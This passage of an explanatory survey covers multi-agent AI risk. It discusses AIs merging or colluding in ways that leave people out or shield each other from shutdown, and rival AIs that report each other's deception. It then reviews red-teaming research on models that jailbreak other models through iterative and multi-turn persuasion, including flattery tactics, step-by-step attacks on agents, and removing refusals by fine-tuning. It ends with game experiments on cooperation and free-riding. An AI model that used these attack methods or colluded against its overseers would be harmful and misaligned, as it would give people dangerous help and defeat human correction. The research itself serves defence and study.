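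McCluskey suggests starting with training data. Much of the writing about AI in that data assumes that the next system will be hostile to the current one, which could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Developers could add examples of AIs combining their goals or setting up a joint parliament to settle differences. They could also train models to be more averse to conflict and less confident that a hasty attack would work.

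He makes only a modest claim for the idea. He puts the chance that a leading AI will want to attempt this kind of conquest in the next ten years at under 5%. He also thinks the AI is more likely to see that it can't win or, less probably, to see both a clear need for war and a clear path to victory. Friendlier training would make little difference in either case. He thinks there is a bigger risk that people will gradually lose control to AIs that subtly deceive them, and that more cooperation between AIs would be a bad trade if it increased that risk.

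He answers that people should discourage cooperation between AIs only in a few situations, mainly when they are using AIs to check one another for deception. But he expects this selective cooperation to be harder to train than general cooperation. An AI that has learned to accommodate other AIs in almost all situations has to stop doing so when another AI would benefit most from its help.

Critics of the proposal argue that AIs will learn to cooperate anyway, because businesses will need them to. For example, a patient's agent and a doctor's agent have to agree on an appointment. If that is right, extra training adds little, and the harder task is to get AIs to cooperate with people. Critics also worry that agents who coordinate well could act together in their millions, leaving people no time to notice and correct a problem.

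Researchers could test both halves of McCluskey's argument in simulation. They could give models a rival of uncertain strength and the option to attack first, then see whether the extra training reduces attacks. They would also need to give the same models a chance to report another AI's deception to a person. If the training reduced first strikes without reducing reporting, that would be good evidence for the proposal, while a drop in reporting would support McCluskey's own worry.

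### Deals that leave people out

AIs might become so good at making agreements that they have no need to include people. Wei Dai (2019), in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, expects AIs to coordinate more cheaply and on a larger scale than people can. His main example is merging. Suppose two AIs each have a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the AI wants it. If the rules are U₁ and U₂, the AIs could build a single successor that maximises:

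*w*U₁ + (1 − *w*)U₂

The weight *w*, between 0 and 1, would reflect each AI's bargaining strength. However fair the merger, human welfare affects the successor's choices only if it already counts in U₁ or U₂.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a hopeful argument, comparing people in a world of far more capable machines to retirees who have moved to a foreign country. The retirees need the locals to obey the law, not to love them. If machines keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect human property, people could live comfortably. Dai replies that AIs that can merge don't need law to keep the peace with each other, so they don't have that reason to preserve the laws that protect people.

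Dai also sees a problem for safety work, where many researchers want AIs to be corrigible, meaning that people can shut them down or change how they work. He says a corrigible AI seemingly couldn't merge with one that isn't, because people would keep the power to alter part of the result. If merging is a big advantage, corrigible AIs will lose out to others.

Outsiders can lose even when insiders are rivals. European powers were rivals in the 1880s, but they met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African state took part.

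There are good reasons to doubt that merging will be easy. Jonathan Paulson (2023), in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?*, notes that AIs increasingly look unlikely to have explicit utility functions, so there is nothing obvious to add together. He also doubts that AIs could build trust by reading each other's code, which he compares to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's brain scans. Software that can copy itself elsewhere may also escape punishment for breaking a promise more easily than a person can.

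Dai's supporters answer that AIs could negotiate a compromise and jointly train a successor on it, without writing down any utility function. That is possible in principle, but each AI would need a way to check that the successor had learned the compromise, and people already have trouble checking what a model has learned. Dai's argument would be much stronger if two differently trained models were shown to build and verify such a successor, and weaker if they repeatedly failed while getting better at other tasks.

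Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has a similar worry based on evolution. He argues that developers and users copy the AIs that do well and drop the ones that don't, so competition will favour AIs that spread themselves at others' expense. In *Cooperation*, part of his textbook *AI Safety Book*, he writes that evolution can also produce cooperation, because groups whose members help each other can beat groups whose members don't. But AIs selected this way might favour other AIs over humans.

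Returning favours can go wrong in the same way, because people are slow. Suppose an agent values a benefit 10% less for each round it has to wait. A favour that another AI returns in the next round keeps 90% of its value, but one that a person returns after 20 rounds keeps only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The agent would gain from doing the person a favour only if it got back more than eight times what it gave up. A very patient agent wouldn't have this bias, so developers could test for it by varying only the delay before a favour is returned.

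Selection doesn't have to work against people, since people currently do much of the selecting. A company that notices its purchasing agent doing favours for the seller's agent will probably replace it. Hendrycks's conclusion holds only if customers don't notice such behaviour, or tolerate it because the agents are otherwise profitable. AI Safety Book also considers a powerful AI that enforces rules on other AIs, but warns that people could lose control of it.

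Other writers think that agents that differ from each other can usually coexist. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* uses examples from nature to argue that powerful agents with different goals mostly end up helping, avoiding or ignoring each other. *AI Co-operation and AI Alignment*, a 2026 post written after news that AI agents had jointly attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, asks whether mutual benefit between people and AIs might be easier to achieve than shared goals. It points out that Liechtenstein and Nauru survive in a world of nuclear powers that could destroy them instantly.

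But the examples from nature involve creatures that can harm each other, and small states benefit from international law and from larger states that don't want their neighbours to expand. The main difficulty, which the post itself raises, is explaining why AIs would keep repaying favours once they no longer needed people. An experiment could address this by having agents bargain with a human player and then quietly removing the player's power to refuse or retaliate. If the agents' offers stayed the same, something other than bargaining power would be protecting the player, but if the offers became much worse, the agents' earlier generosity would not have shown how they treat someone powerless.

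### Organic alignment

If people can't rely on their usefulness to AIs, they may need AIs that care about them. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, thinks this care could develop from relationships between agents. Core Memory's *Emmett Shear Is Back With Softmax* reported that he had started a ten-person company in San Francisco with Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin to pursue what they call organic alignment.

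Softmax's mission statement, *Align to flourish*, defines organic alignment as what happens when individuals who depend on each other take on a shared goal, the healthy development of the group. Its main example is the body, where liver cells and muscle cells do very different work but all serve the organism. Softmax contrasts this with "hierarchical" alignment, in which people give an AI rules or orders. It argues that this kind of control works best when the AI is weak and fails as the AI becomes more capable than the person or rulebook in charge. It expects an AI that is good at learning its place in a group to get better at staying aligned as it becomes more intelligent.

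Softmax first wants simple agents in game-like worlds to learn to align with each other in small groups. Those groups would then act as larger agents and learn to form still larger groups. After enough repetitions, the agents would be capable enough to align with humans in the same way. Because humans are involved only at the last stage, success at the earlier stages would not show that the agents care about anyone outside their group.

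The mission statement, published in April 2025, contains no experimental results. A technical talk, dated July 2025 on Softmax's *Media* page, covers how the company uses simulations with many learning agents to evolve cooperation, and its *Writing* page lists an April 2026 piece on teaching AI to "supercooperate". By October 2026 Softmax was offering leagues of multiplayer games in which people and their coding agents compete and cooperate. It tells users that the skills their agents gain there carry over to the real world, but its description of the leagues includes no measurements to support this. The leagues do let Softmax study agents alongside people, which its theory will eventually require.

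The comparison with the body has a serious weakness. Nearly all the cells in a body carry the same genes, and most can pass them on only if the body survives and reproduces, so their interests match before any learning takes place. People and AIs have no such common inheritance. Bodies also routinely kill their own cells for the good of the whole, so a group can be healthy without each member being safe.

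Shear acknowledges that organic alignment can fail, and has compared its failures to cancer and those of hierarchical control to coups. Bodies hold back most cancers because cells generally cooperate and the immune system attacks many that don't. A group of AIs and people would need some equivalent that worked even against members more capable than the people. Competition adds to the difficulty, because a group of AIs that doesn't spend resources on looking after people can grow faster than one that does, unless something stops it.

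A group can also flourish at other people's expense. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents reached more effective but less ethical solutions than single agents did. The teams shared a task and weren't trained the way Softmax proposes, but the finding suggests that how well a group's members get along is a poor guide to how they treat outsiders.

Softmax's central claim can still be tested. Researchers could train some agents to care about their group and others to do the same tasks without that training. They could then put each group in a situation where it would gain by harming a person it had never met. If the agents trained to care gave up more than the others to protect that person, their care would have spread beyond the group. If they protected only each other, for instance by shielding a fellow agent from shutdown, the training would have produced only loyalty between AIs.

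### Rival AIs that check each other

David Brin, an American science-fiction writer, wants AIs to be rivals. He argues that courts, markets, science and elections work because ambitious people have reasons to expose each other's faults, which he calls reciprocal accountability. People may be too slow to catch a very capable AI in a lie, but another AI of similar ability could, and people could reward it for doing so. Brin also wants every AI to have a verifiable identity, so that one caught cheating can't start again under a new name.

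Computer scientists have proved a limited version of this. In their model, a person takes advice from several AIs whose interests all differ somewhat from the person's. If the person's interests lie close to some mixture of the advisers' interests, competition between them can lead to decisions about as good as a perfectly loyal adviser would produce. A buyer who wants a laptop that is both cheap and reliable might do well with one adviser that favours cheap models and another that favours reliable ones. More varied advisers make the condition easier to meet. But if both advisers favour the same manufacturer, no mixture of their interests matches the buyer's. The result covers only advice to a person who makes the decision, so it doesn't apply to AIs that can act on their own or seize what they want.

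Besides a variety of AIs, Brin's proposal requires that the AIs see enough of each other's behaviour to find wrongdoing, and that people can judge whether an accusation is true. No single AI can be so far ahead that the others are unable or afraid to check it. The reward for reporting also has to be worth more than a share in whatever the wrongdoer is gaining, and the AIs have to trust people to deliver it.

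The most important factor is whether the AIs decide independently. Suppose 30 AIs know about a plot, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the plot stays secret with probability 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. If all 30 are copies of one model and always make the same choice, it stays secret with probability 95%, the same as if only one AI knew. Many agents run on the same few models, so even a large group of competing agents may include very few that decide independently.

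Rivalry is dangerous too, because an AI rewarded for defeating other AIs is under the kind of pressure that Clifton identifies as a source of spite. The bargaining table shows how spite narrows the range of possible peaceful agreements. An AI could also profit from making false accusations. Courts limit false accusations among people by demanding evidence and punishing perjury, and Brin's system would need similar rules.

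A simple experiment could test Brin's proposal against the friendlier ones. Researchers could have one AI misbehave in front of several others, let it offer them a share of the gains, and reward accurate reports. If Brin is right, the witnesses will report it, especially if they come from different developers, whereas Dai's argument implies that capable enough witnesses will take the deal. The experiment would also need trials in which the accused AI had done nothing wrong, since a system that produces many false reports would give AIs a reason to attack each other first.

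## Language models that talk other models out of their rules, from 2022

Developers already use AI systems to find faults in other AI systems, as Brin would like, although they control the process and usually do it before release. They call this red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In 2022 the attacking models wrote lists of test questions, and by 2025 they could carry out a whole conversation. The same skill could help anyone trying to get forbidden output from someone else's model.

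### From lists of questions to a loop

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a chatbot from the AI company DeepMind with half a million questions written by a language model instead of by paid people. A classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's answers, or 3.7%, as offensive.

The researchers then trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it drew offensive answers. The most aggressive version drew them more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Exploiting one weakness repeatedly would suit an attacker, who needs only one method that works, but it is less useful to a developer, who wants to find as many different faults as possible.

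The question-writer did not receive the answers while it was writing. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) added this feedback, using an attacker, a target and a judge. The attacker writes a prompt meant to get a particular forbidden answer, the target replies, and the judge decides whether the reply counts as a jailbreak. If it doesn't, the attacker uses the reply and the verdict to write a better prompt.

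Chao and colleagues tried 100 harmful requests on each of seven models, with up to 90 attempts per request. They succeeded on 88% of requests to the open model Vicuna, 73% to Google's Gemini Pro and 48% to OpenAI's GPT-4, but 4% to Meta's Llama 2 and none to Anthropic's Claude 2. Successes against GPT-4 took about 24 attempts on average. An older method, which searches for strings of characters that are meaningless to people, used about 256,000 attempts per request against Vicuna and Llama 2.

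These rates also depend on the judge. When Chao and colleagues compared possible judges with human experts, the one they chose missed 47% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of the other replies. Misses lower the reported success rate and false alarms raise it, and a loop of up to 90 attempts allows many chances for a false alarm.

In this loop, the target received each prompt with no record of earlier attempts, so the attacker could improve a single message but couldn't lead up to a request over several turns.

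### Reasoning models as jailbreak agents

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) let the attacker use a whole conversation. The attackers were four reasoning models, which work through a problem in private notes before answering, so they can plan in text that the target doesn't receive.

Each attacker tried to get each of nine targets to comply with 70 harmful requests, for a total of 2,520 conversations. The requests covered seven areas, including cybercrime, poison and weapons. The attacker's system prompt contained the request and advice on persuasion and handling refusals. The target's system prompt described it only as a helpful assistant. After a neutral greeting, the two models talked for ten turns without human help.

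Three judge models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3, scored each of the 25,200 replies from 0 to 5, where 5 meant guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow. The judges' average scores agreed closely with the researchers' own scores on a sample of 100 replies. But the researchers could check only some of the instructions for accuracy, so even replies that scored 5 might not have worked.

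Their headline result is a success rate of 97.14%. This means that 68 of the 70 requests got a top-scoring reply from at least one target in conversation with at least one attacker. Each request had 36 attacker-target pairs in which to succeed. If the 36 conversations were independent and equally likely to succeed, a chance of only about 9.4% in each would produce the same headline:

1 − (1 − 0.094)³⁶ ≈ 0.97

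The conversations were not independent, so 9.4% is not an estimate of the real rate. But the calculation shows that the headline result is a poor guide to any single conversation. The results for individual models are more informative.

| Role | Model | Requests that reached the top score, out of 70 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker (any of nine targets) | DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 90% |
| | Grok 3 Mini | 61 | 87.14% |
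| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.43% |
| | Qwen3 235B | 9 | 12.86% |
| Target (any of four attackers) | DeepSeek-V3 | 63 | 90% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.43% |
| | Qwen3 30B | 50 | 71.43% |
| | GPT-4o | 43 | 61.43% |
| | o4-mini | 24 | 34.29% |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 32.86% |
| | Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 | 2.86% |

The headline figure is about right for someone who wants dangerous instructions and doesn't mind which model provides them, because they can choose the weakest target. For a company that runs one model, the rate for that model is more relevant, though it is approximate because it is based on only 70 requests. In their 2025 preprint, Hagendorff and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 9.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

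### Why some attackers failed or withdrew

Qwen3 235B often told the target its strategy or the questions it planned to ask, although its instructions forbade this. The target could then block the attempt. At other times, Qwen3 confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

DeepSeek-R1 often succeeded and then stopped. Once it recognised the target's answer as a jailbreak, it sometimes cited ethical or safety limits and refused to go on. At other times it summarised what the target had written. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually thanked the target and asked nothing more. Grok 3 Mini kept pressing for details and practical applications. Its conversations had the highest average harm score, 2.19 compared with 1.85 for DeepSeek-R1, although it succeeded on two fewer requests than DeepSeek-R1 did.

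An attacker that withdraws this late protects nobody, because the target has already given the harmful answer. The attacker's safety training would help only if it made the attacker refuse the task at the start.

As a control, Hagendorff and colleagues put the 70 requests directly to the targets. DeepSeek-V3 gave top-scoring answers most often, but to only 4.28% of requests, compared with 90% when the attackers tried to persuade it. Some of that difference comes from the number of tries, since the attackers got up to 40 replies from it for each request, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the persuasion mattered.

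In another control, DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, was the attacker on a random subset of the requests. Only four of 900 replies got the top score, and Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential. There is reason to doubt this, because the average harm score in DeepSeek-V3's conversations was 0.89, higher than the 0.55 for Qwen3 235B, which is a reasoning model. Two models can also differ in many ways besides reasoning, so a better test would use one model as the attacker with its reasoning switched on and then off.

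The attackers were "autonomous" in the sense that no person intervened during the conversation, but people had supplied the goal and much of the method. The full instructions listed persuasive tactics, and the attackers mostly used those. When the system prompt contained only a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attacker did not appear able to succeed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that these models would attack another AI on their own initiative.

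The most common tactic was flattery or attempts to build rapport, which appeared in 84.75% of cases, ahead of claims about education or research (68.56%) and hypothetical scenarios (65.67%). Hagendorff and colleagues counted the tactics but did not test which ones caused the successes. Even so, the finding matters for proposals to put AIs on good terms, because a model that relaxes its rules for a friendly partner would be easy to exploit. The targets were not told in their instructions that they were talking to another AI, so it is unknown whether they would have trusted an AI more than a person.

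### Do stronger models weaken everyone's safeguards?

Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each more capable generation of models gets better at breaking the safeguards of earlier ones. They say this could make AI models as a whole less secure. But newer models are also targets, and they may get better at resisting attacks.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured both effects in more than 600 attacker-target pairs. They used four attack methods, including Chao and colleagues' loop, on 50 harmful requests. They counted a request as a success if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and for each pair they used the success rate of the best method. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, as a rough measure of capability.

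More capable models were better attackers and also harder targets. What mattered most was the gap between the two. Panfilov and colleagues' median trend is:

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × [logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)] − 0.79

Here logit(*p*) is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), which stretches the scale near 0 and 1. The table applies the formula to two invented models, an old one that scores 60% on the exam and a new one that scores 80%.

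| Attacker | Target | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 31% |
| New | Old | 71% |
| Old | New | 8% |
| New | New | 31% |

An old model that stays in service becomes much easier to break when a new attacker arrives, which supports the narrower version of Hagendorff and colleagues' warning. But when attackers and targets improve together, the predicted rate of successful attacks doesn't change, so better models don't necessarily make the newest systems less safe. Hagendorff and colleagues' experiment can't settle the matter because it didn't track attack success across generations of models.

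Safety training can also move a model well away from the trend. Four early Llama models resisted much better than their exam scores predicted, while later Llama models followed the trend. Among Hagendorff and colleagues' targets, Llama 3.1 70B resisted far better than the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. A developer can therefore make a model harder to attack without making it more capable, although Panfilov and colleagues note that the Llama 2 models also sometimes refused harmless requests.

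Safety-trained models typically refuse to take part in red teaming, so Panfilov and colleagues first removed the refusals from their attacker models by training them further on only about 1,500 harmful examples. Anyone who can download and retrain a model can do the same, so these refusals are weak protection. The release of a strong open model can therefore put existing systems at risk, even if those systems haven't changed.

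Models' scores in subjects such as psychology, health and philosophy predicted their attacking skill better than their scores in science and engineering did. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers may draw on an understanding of how people think and behave. The correlation is fairly weak evidence for this, since more capable models do better in nearly every subject.

They also forecast that human red-teamers will have less success as models overtake them, leaving developers more dependent on AI attackers to find faults. They represent a person as an attacker with a fixed exam score of 89.8%. But people can learn new tricks and reuse them on other requests, so their success could fall more slowly than forecast.

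### Leading an agent one step at a time

Someone has to carry out a chatbot's harmful instructions before they do any damage, but an agent with tools can do the harm itself. Petersen, writing for the Swiss university EPFL, reports that Meta admitted in June 2026 that attackers had tricked its support assistant into giving them access to Instagram accounts. The attackers used persuasion and no malicious code.

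*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) presents STING, an automated system for attacking such agents. One model invents a harmless-seeming character and divides the harmful goal into steps. If the goal is to publish a faked video as genuine, the character might ask for background research, then a picture, then an animation and finally a post. A second model plays the character and makes the requests. Two more models check whether the target has refused and whether it has finished the current step, so the attacker can rephrase the request or move on.

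Talokar and colleagues tested 44 harmful tasks, each worded in four ways. Petersen calls the resulting 176 prompts "scenarios", but they cover only 44 different tasks. The score in the table measures how fully the agent carried out the harmful task, for instance whether it used the right tools in the right order.

| Target | Harm score, single request | Harm score, STING |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 72.7 |
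| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 32.3 |

The score roughly doubled for three of the five models, while the small increase for Gemini 3 Flash is within the margin of error. Gemini was the most compliant with single requests, so a test that used only those would have ranked it as less safe than Qwen3-Next and DeepSeek-V3.2, even though it resisted step-by-step attacks better than either.

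STING could try up to ten plans per prompt, and only the best result counted, which gave it an advantage over a single request. But extra tries can't explain the whole increase. An older multi-turn method designed for chatbots could try five plans but scored lower than the single request on every model. With five plans, STING still scored 28.0 against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Talokar and colleagues also counted how often the target completed every step of at least one plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so for 25.9% of prompts that didn't name the available tools and 31.7% of those that did. For Qwen3-Next the figures were 82.9% and 87.4%. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 rates don't show that it is weaker than Claude 4 Sonnet, for which Hagendorff and colleagues found a rate of 2.86%, because the two studies defined success differently. Hagendorff and colleagues counted only detailed instructions for doing harm,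 while in STING a plan succeeded once the target had completed all its steps.

A success rate also doesn't show how many plans the attacker had to try. If half of all attacks on one model succeed with the first plan, and half of those on another succeed only with the tenth, both models have a success rate of 50%. Talokar and colleagues propose adding up the share of attacks that have succeeded after one plan, after two, and so on up to ten. The first model then scores 10 × 0.5 = 5 and the second scores 0.5. On this measure too, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most resistant of the five models and Qwen3-Next the least.

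The five models, all from 2025, were their developers' most recent at the time. They differed widely in resistance, and even the most resistant carried out a substantial part of the harmful work. Newer models have since appeared, so the scores do not measure the best resistance available in late 2026.

### What makes a target harder to persuade

Target models are usually safer when they reason before answering. In English, the version of Qwen3-Next that reasons first scored 14.5% lower for harm than the version that doesn't. GPT-5.1 was also safer with reasoning than without, but a medium amount was safer than a high amount.

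More reasoning could make a model less safe if it leads the model to abandon a correct refusal. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "self-jailbreak" in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*. They found that a reasoning model can recognise a request as harmful and then override that judgment before it answers, according to the Indian newspaper Financial Express. To prevent this, they train the model with safety corrections at several stages of its reasoning. Nobody has shown that self-jailbreak explains the result for GPT-5.1.

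Earlier studies of chatbots found weaker safeguards in languages with little training data, but STING did not find this consistently among agents. Qwen3-Next, for instance, was harder to jailbreak in Telugu than in English, apparently because the agent made mistakes with its tools. Petersen adds that attackers who switched languages between steps could be far more successful, so tests in one language may miss a weakness.

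Talokar and colleagues also compared three inexpensive defences on Qwen3-Next:

- A filter that looks for jailbreaks in the user's messages cut the harm score by only 3.8% in English. Step-by-step requests probably get past it because few of them look suspicious on their own.
- A moderation service that checks both sides of the conversation cut it by 12.5%.
- A system prompt with safety instructions cut it by 38.9%, and lowered the agent's performance on harmless tasks by 5.7%.

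The safety prompt was clearly the best of these defences, but it didn't make a weak model as resistant as a strong one. Qwen3-Next's score against five plans would fall from 67.8 to about 41, still well above the 29.7 that GPT-5.1 scored with no added defence.

Hagendorff and colleagues had similar success when they added a reminder to every message the target received, instructing it to refuse firmly if any earlier message had asked for something harmful or pushed the conversation towards it. In a test on ten requests with DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker, only five of 900 messages led to a top-scoring reply. They did not measure how often the reminder made models refuse harmless requests.

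Neither team tested its defence against an attacker designed to defeat it, and Talokar and colleagues leave stronger adaptive attackers to future work. Retraining KataGo left its core weakness in place, which shows why such a test matters.

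## Whether language-model agents cooperate when left together, from 2023

The jailbreak experiments all began with a person who wanted something forbidden, but agents can also do badly together when nobody intends any harm. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether language models cooperate in games and shared tasks with no attacker among them. Cooperation varies greatly between models, and the most cooperative model in one test can be the least cooperative in another.

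### Repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 1,224 two-player games of ten rounds each. In every round, a model received the rules and the history so far, then picked one of two options. The researchers labelled the options F and J so that words like "cooperate" couldn't sway the choice.

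GPT-4 scored best overall. It did well in the prisoner's dilemma mostly by defecting. Against an opponent that defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. When the researchers told it this opponent's plan in advance, it defected in all ten rounds.

That is rational for a selfish player. The models were told that the game would last ten rounds, and a selfish player defects in the last round because there is no future cooperation to protect. The same reasoning then applies to the ninth round, and to each earlier round back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction. But GPT-4's behaviour was easy to change. When Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it returned to cooperating in the third round.

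GPT-4 did worse in Battle of the Sexes, a game where two players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. People usually settle this by taking turns. GPT-4 failed to coordinate with a partner that alternated, although it improved when it had to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. In tests of the same game in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 neared perfect coordination by the end, GPT-4o coordinated moderately, and Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

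### A shared lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built GovSim, a simulation in which five agents live off one resource for 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, find out what the others caught, and talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

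The agents can safely take half the stock each month, which is 10 tons each when the lake is full. Taking slightly more each month soon empties the lake. If each agent takes 12 tons, 40 tons are left and grow back to 80. The next month 20 are left and grow back to 40, and in the third month the agents take everything. They have caught 160 tons in total, but would have caught 600 over a year by taking 10 tons each per month.

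Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, using fishing, grazing and pollution versions of the problem. GPT-4o made the shared resource last the full year in eight runs, Claude 3 Opus in seven and GPT-4 Turbo in six. Most smaller models used it up in the first month.

Poor foresight, rather than greed, explains much of this overuse. Models that were better at working out what other agents believed also kept the resource alive longer, with a correlation of 0.83. Prompting agents to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did significantly improved survival. Letting agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%, and most of what they said was negotiation.

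The researchers also tested whether cooperation would survive a selfish newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a fifth joined, instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch per agent fell by nearly half. In the successful runs, the four persuaded the newcomer to take less.

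An extension, *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), lets agents write their own fishing laws as short programs and vote on them. In its harshest setting, the lake can't feed all five agents. They readily drafted laws that would remove one member to save the rest, but almost never passed them.

### Generosity to strangers

The agents in GovSim met the same partners every month. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, studied whether agents would help partners they would never meet again. In their Donor Game, each of 12 agents starts with 10 units. The agents are paired up every round, and one agent in each pair can give any part of what it has to the other, who receives double that amount. Roles alternate, and no two agents meet twice, so a recipient can't repay a gift directly. But donors can see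 what the recipient gave in its previous turn and some of the gifts before that, so agents can earn a reputation for generosity.

The agents would finish 12 rounds with an average of 30,720 units if every donor always gave everything, and with 10 units each if nobody gave.

After each game, the richer half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own, and joined the next game. Vallinder and Hughes meant these ten generations as a simplified picture of how users and companies replace agents that do poorly.

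The researchers ran the experiment five times for each of three models, with every agent in a run using the same model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents grew richer on average over the generations, Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little, and GPT-4o agents grew poorer in all five runs. In the published sample strategies, Claude's opening gift rose from 40% of its units to 62%, while GPT-4o's fell from 20% to 6%.

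In a second version, donors could spend some of their own wealth to destroy twice that amount of the recipient's. Claude agents used this punishment in only 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer than before. Gemini agents used it in 14% and ended up much poorer.

Even Claude failed in two of five runs. In those runs, its first-generation gifts averaged 44% and 47%, compared with at least 50% in the successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a society of agents needs a minimum level of initial generosity to avoid collapse, but five runs are too few to establish that.

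GPT-4o was the best model in GovSim and the worst in the Donor Game. Agents in GovSim have to show restraint with partners they can talk to, while agents in the Donor Game have to be generous to strangers. A model's result in one game is therefore a poor basis for calling it cooperative. Neither game includes outsiders who could lose when the agents succeed. Vallinder and Hughes warn that the ability to sustain cooperation would be undesirable in agents that set prices for rival firms.

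### Reasoning models that free-ride

Developers began releasing reasoning models in late 2024, and some of them cooperated poorly. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested each model by having seven copies of it play a 15-round public goods game together. In each round, every agent received 20 points and chose how many to put in a common pot. The software multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally.

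When all seven agents share one pot, an agent gets back only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, of a point for each point it puts in. A selfish agent therefore gives nothing and benefits from what the others give, which economists call free-riding. But if every agent gives all 20 of its points, each gets 32 back. Each round, the agents could also choose between a group whose members could spend points to reward or punish one another and a group without that option.

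| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Share of contributions of 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People in an earlier experiment with the same design contributed 18.3 on average, about as much as Llama 3.3. But they sustained cooperation mainly by punishing, while the models used rewards more. The o1-mini agents often explained their choices in game-theory terms, noting that contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff.

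The paper's title implies that reasoning is the cause, but the evidence for that is mixed. The reasoning models all came from OpenAI and differ from the other models in many ways. Only o3-mini can be compared with itself at different reasoning settings, and its average contribution rose as it reasoned more. Its behaviour also became more erratic at the highest setting, but that result comes from a single run.

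### Newer models in 2026

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested six recent models on four social dilemmas, each played only once. All six defected throughout, whether or not they reasoned first, so defection was no longer specific to reasoning models.

The same models became much more cooperative when the rules gave them a selfish reason to cooperate. Contracts and mediators worked best. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, a player gains one point by defecting. If both players sign a contract that makes anyone who defects against a cooperator give the victim two points, a defector loses more than it gains, so even a selfish player cooperates. A mediator is a trusted program that plays for anyone who delegates to it. It can cooperate if both players delegate and defect if only one does. Repeated play also helped, but much less when partners changed.

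In other tests, agents often cooperated without contracts. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a bias towards cooperating in repeated prisoner's dilemmas for 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In the games that measure cooperation, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

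Those two figures are not strictly comparable. The smaller models played both each other and simple scripted strategies, while nine leading models, including Opus 4.6, played only the scripts, with one trial for each combination. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more often if its opponents do. The models' responses to a partner's last move are more informative. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its partner defected. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated in either case.

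Models that had behaved similarly in earlier rounds differed in the tenth and final round, when nobody could retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in that round. Gemini 3 Pro never did, although it had cooperated more than half the time through round nine. A business partner that judged the Gemini agent by its first nine rounds would wrongly expect it to cooperate in the tenth.

Agents can also cooperate steadily without adjusting to the situation. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave each of six agents 40 units for a ten-round game. Each round, an agent could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the pool reached 120 units, the agents kept what they had left. Otherwise, a disaster wiped out everyone's remaining units with probability *p*.

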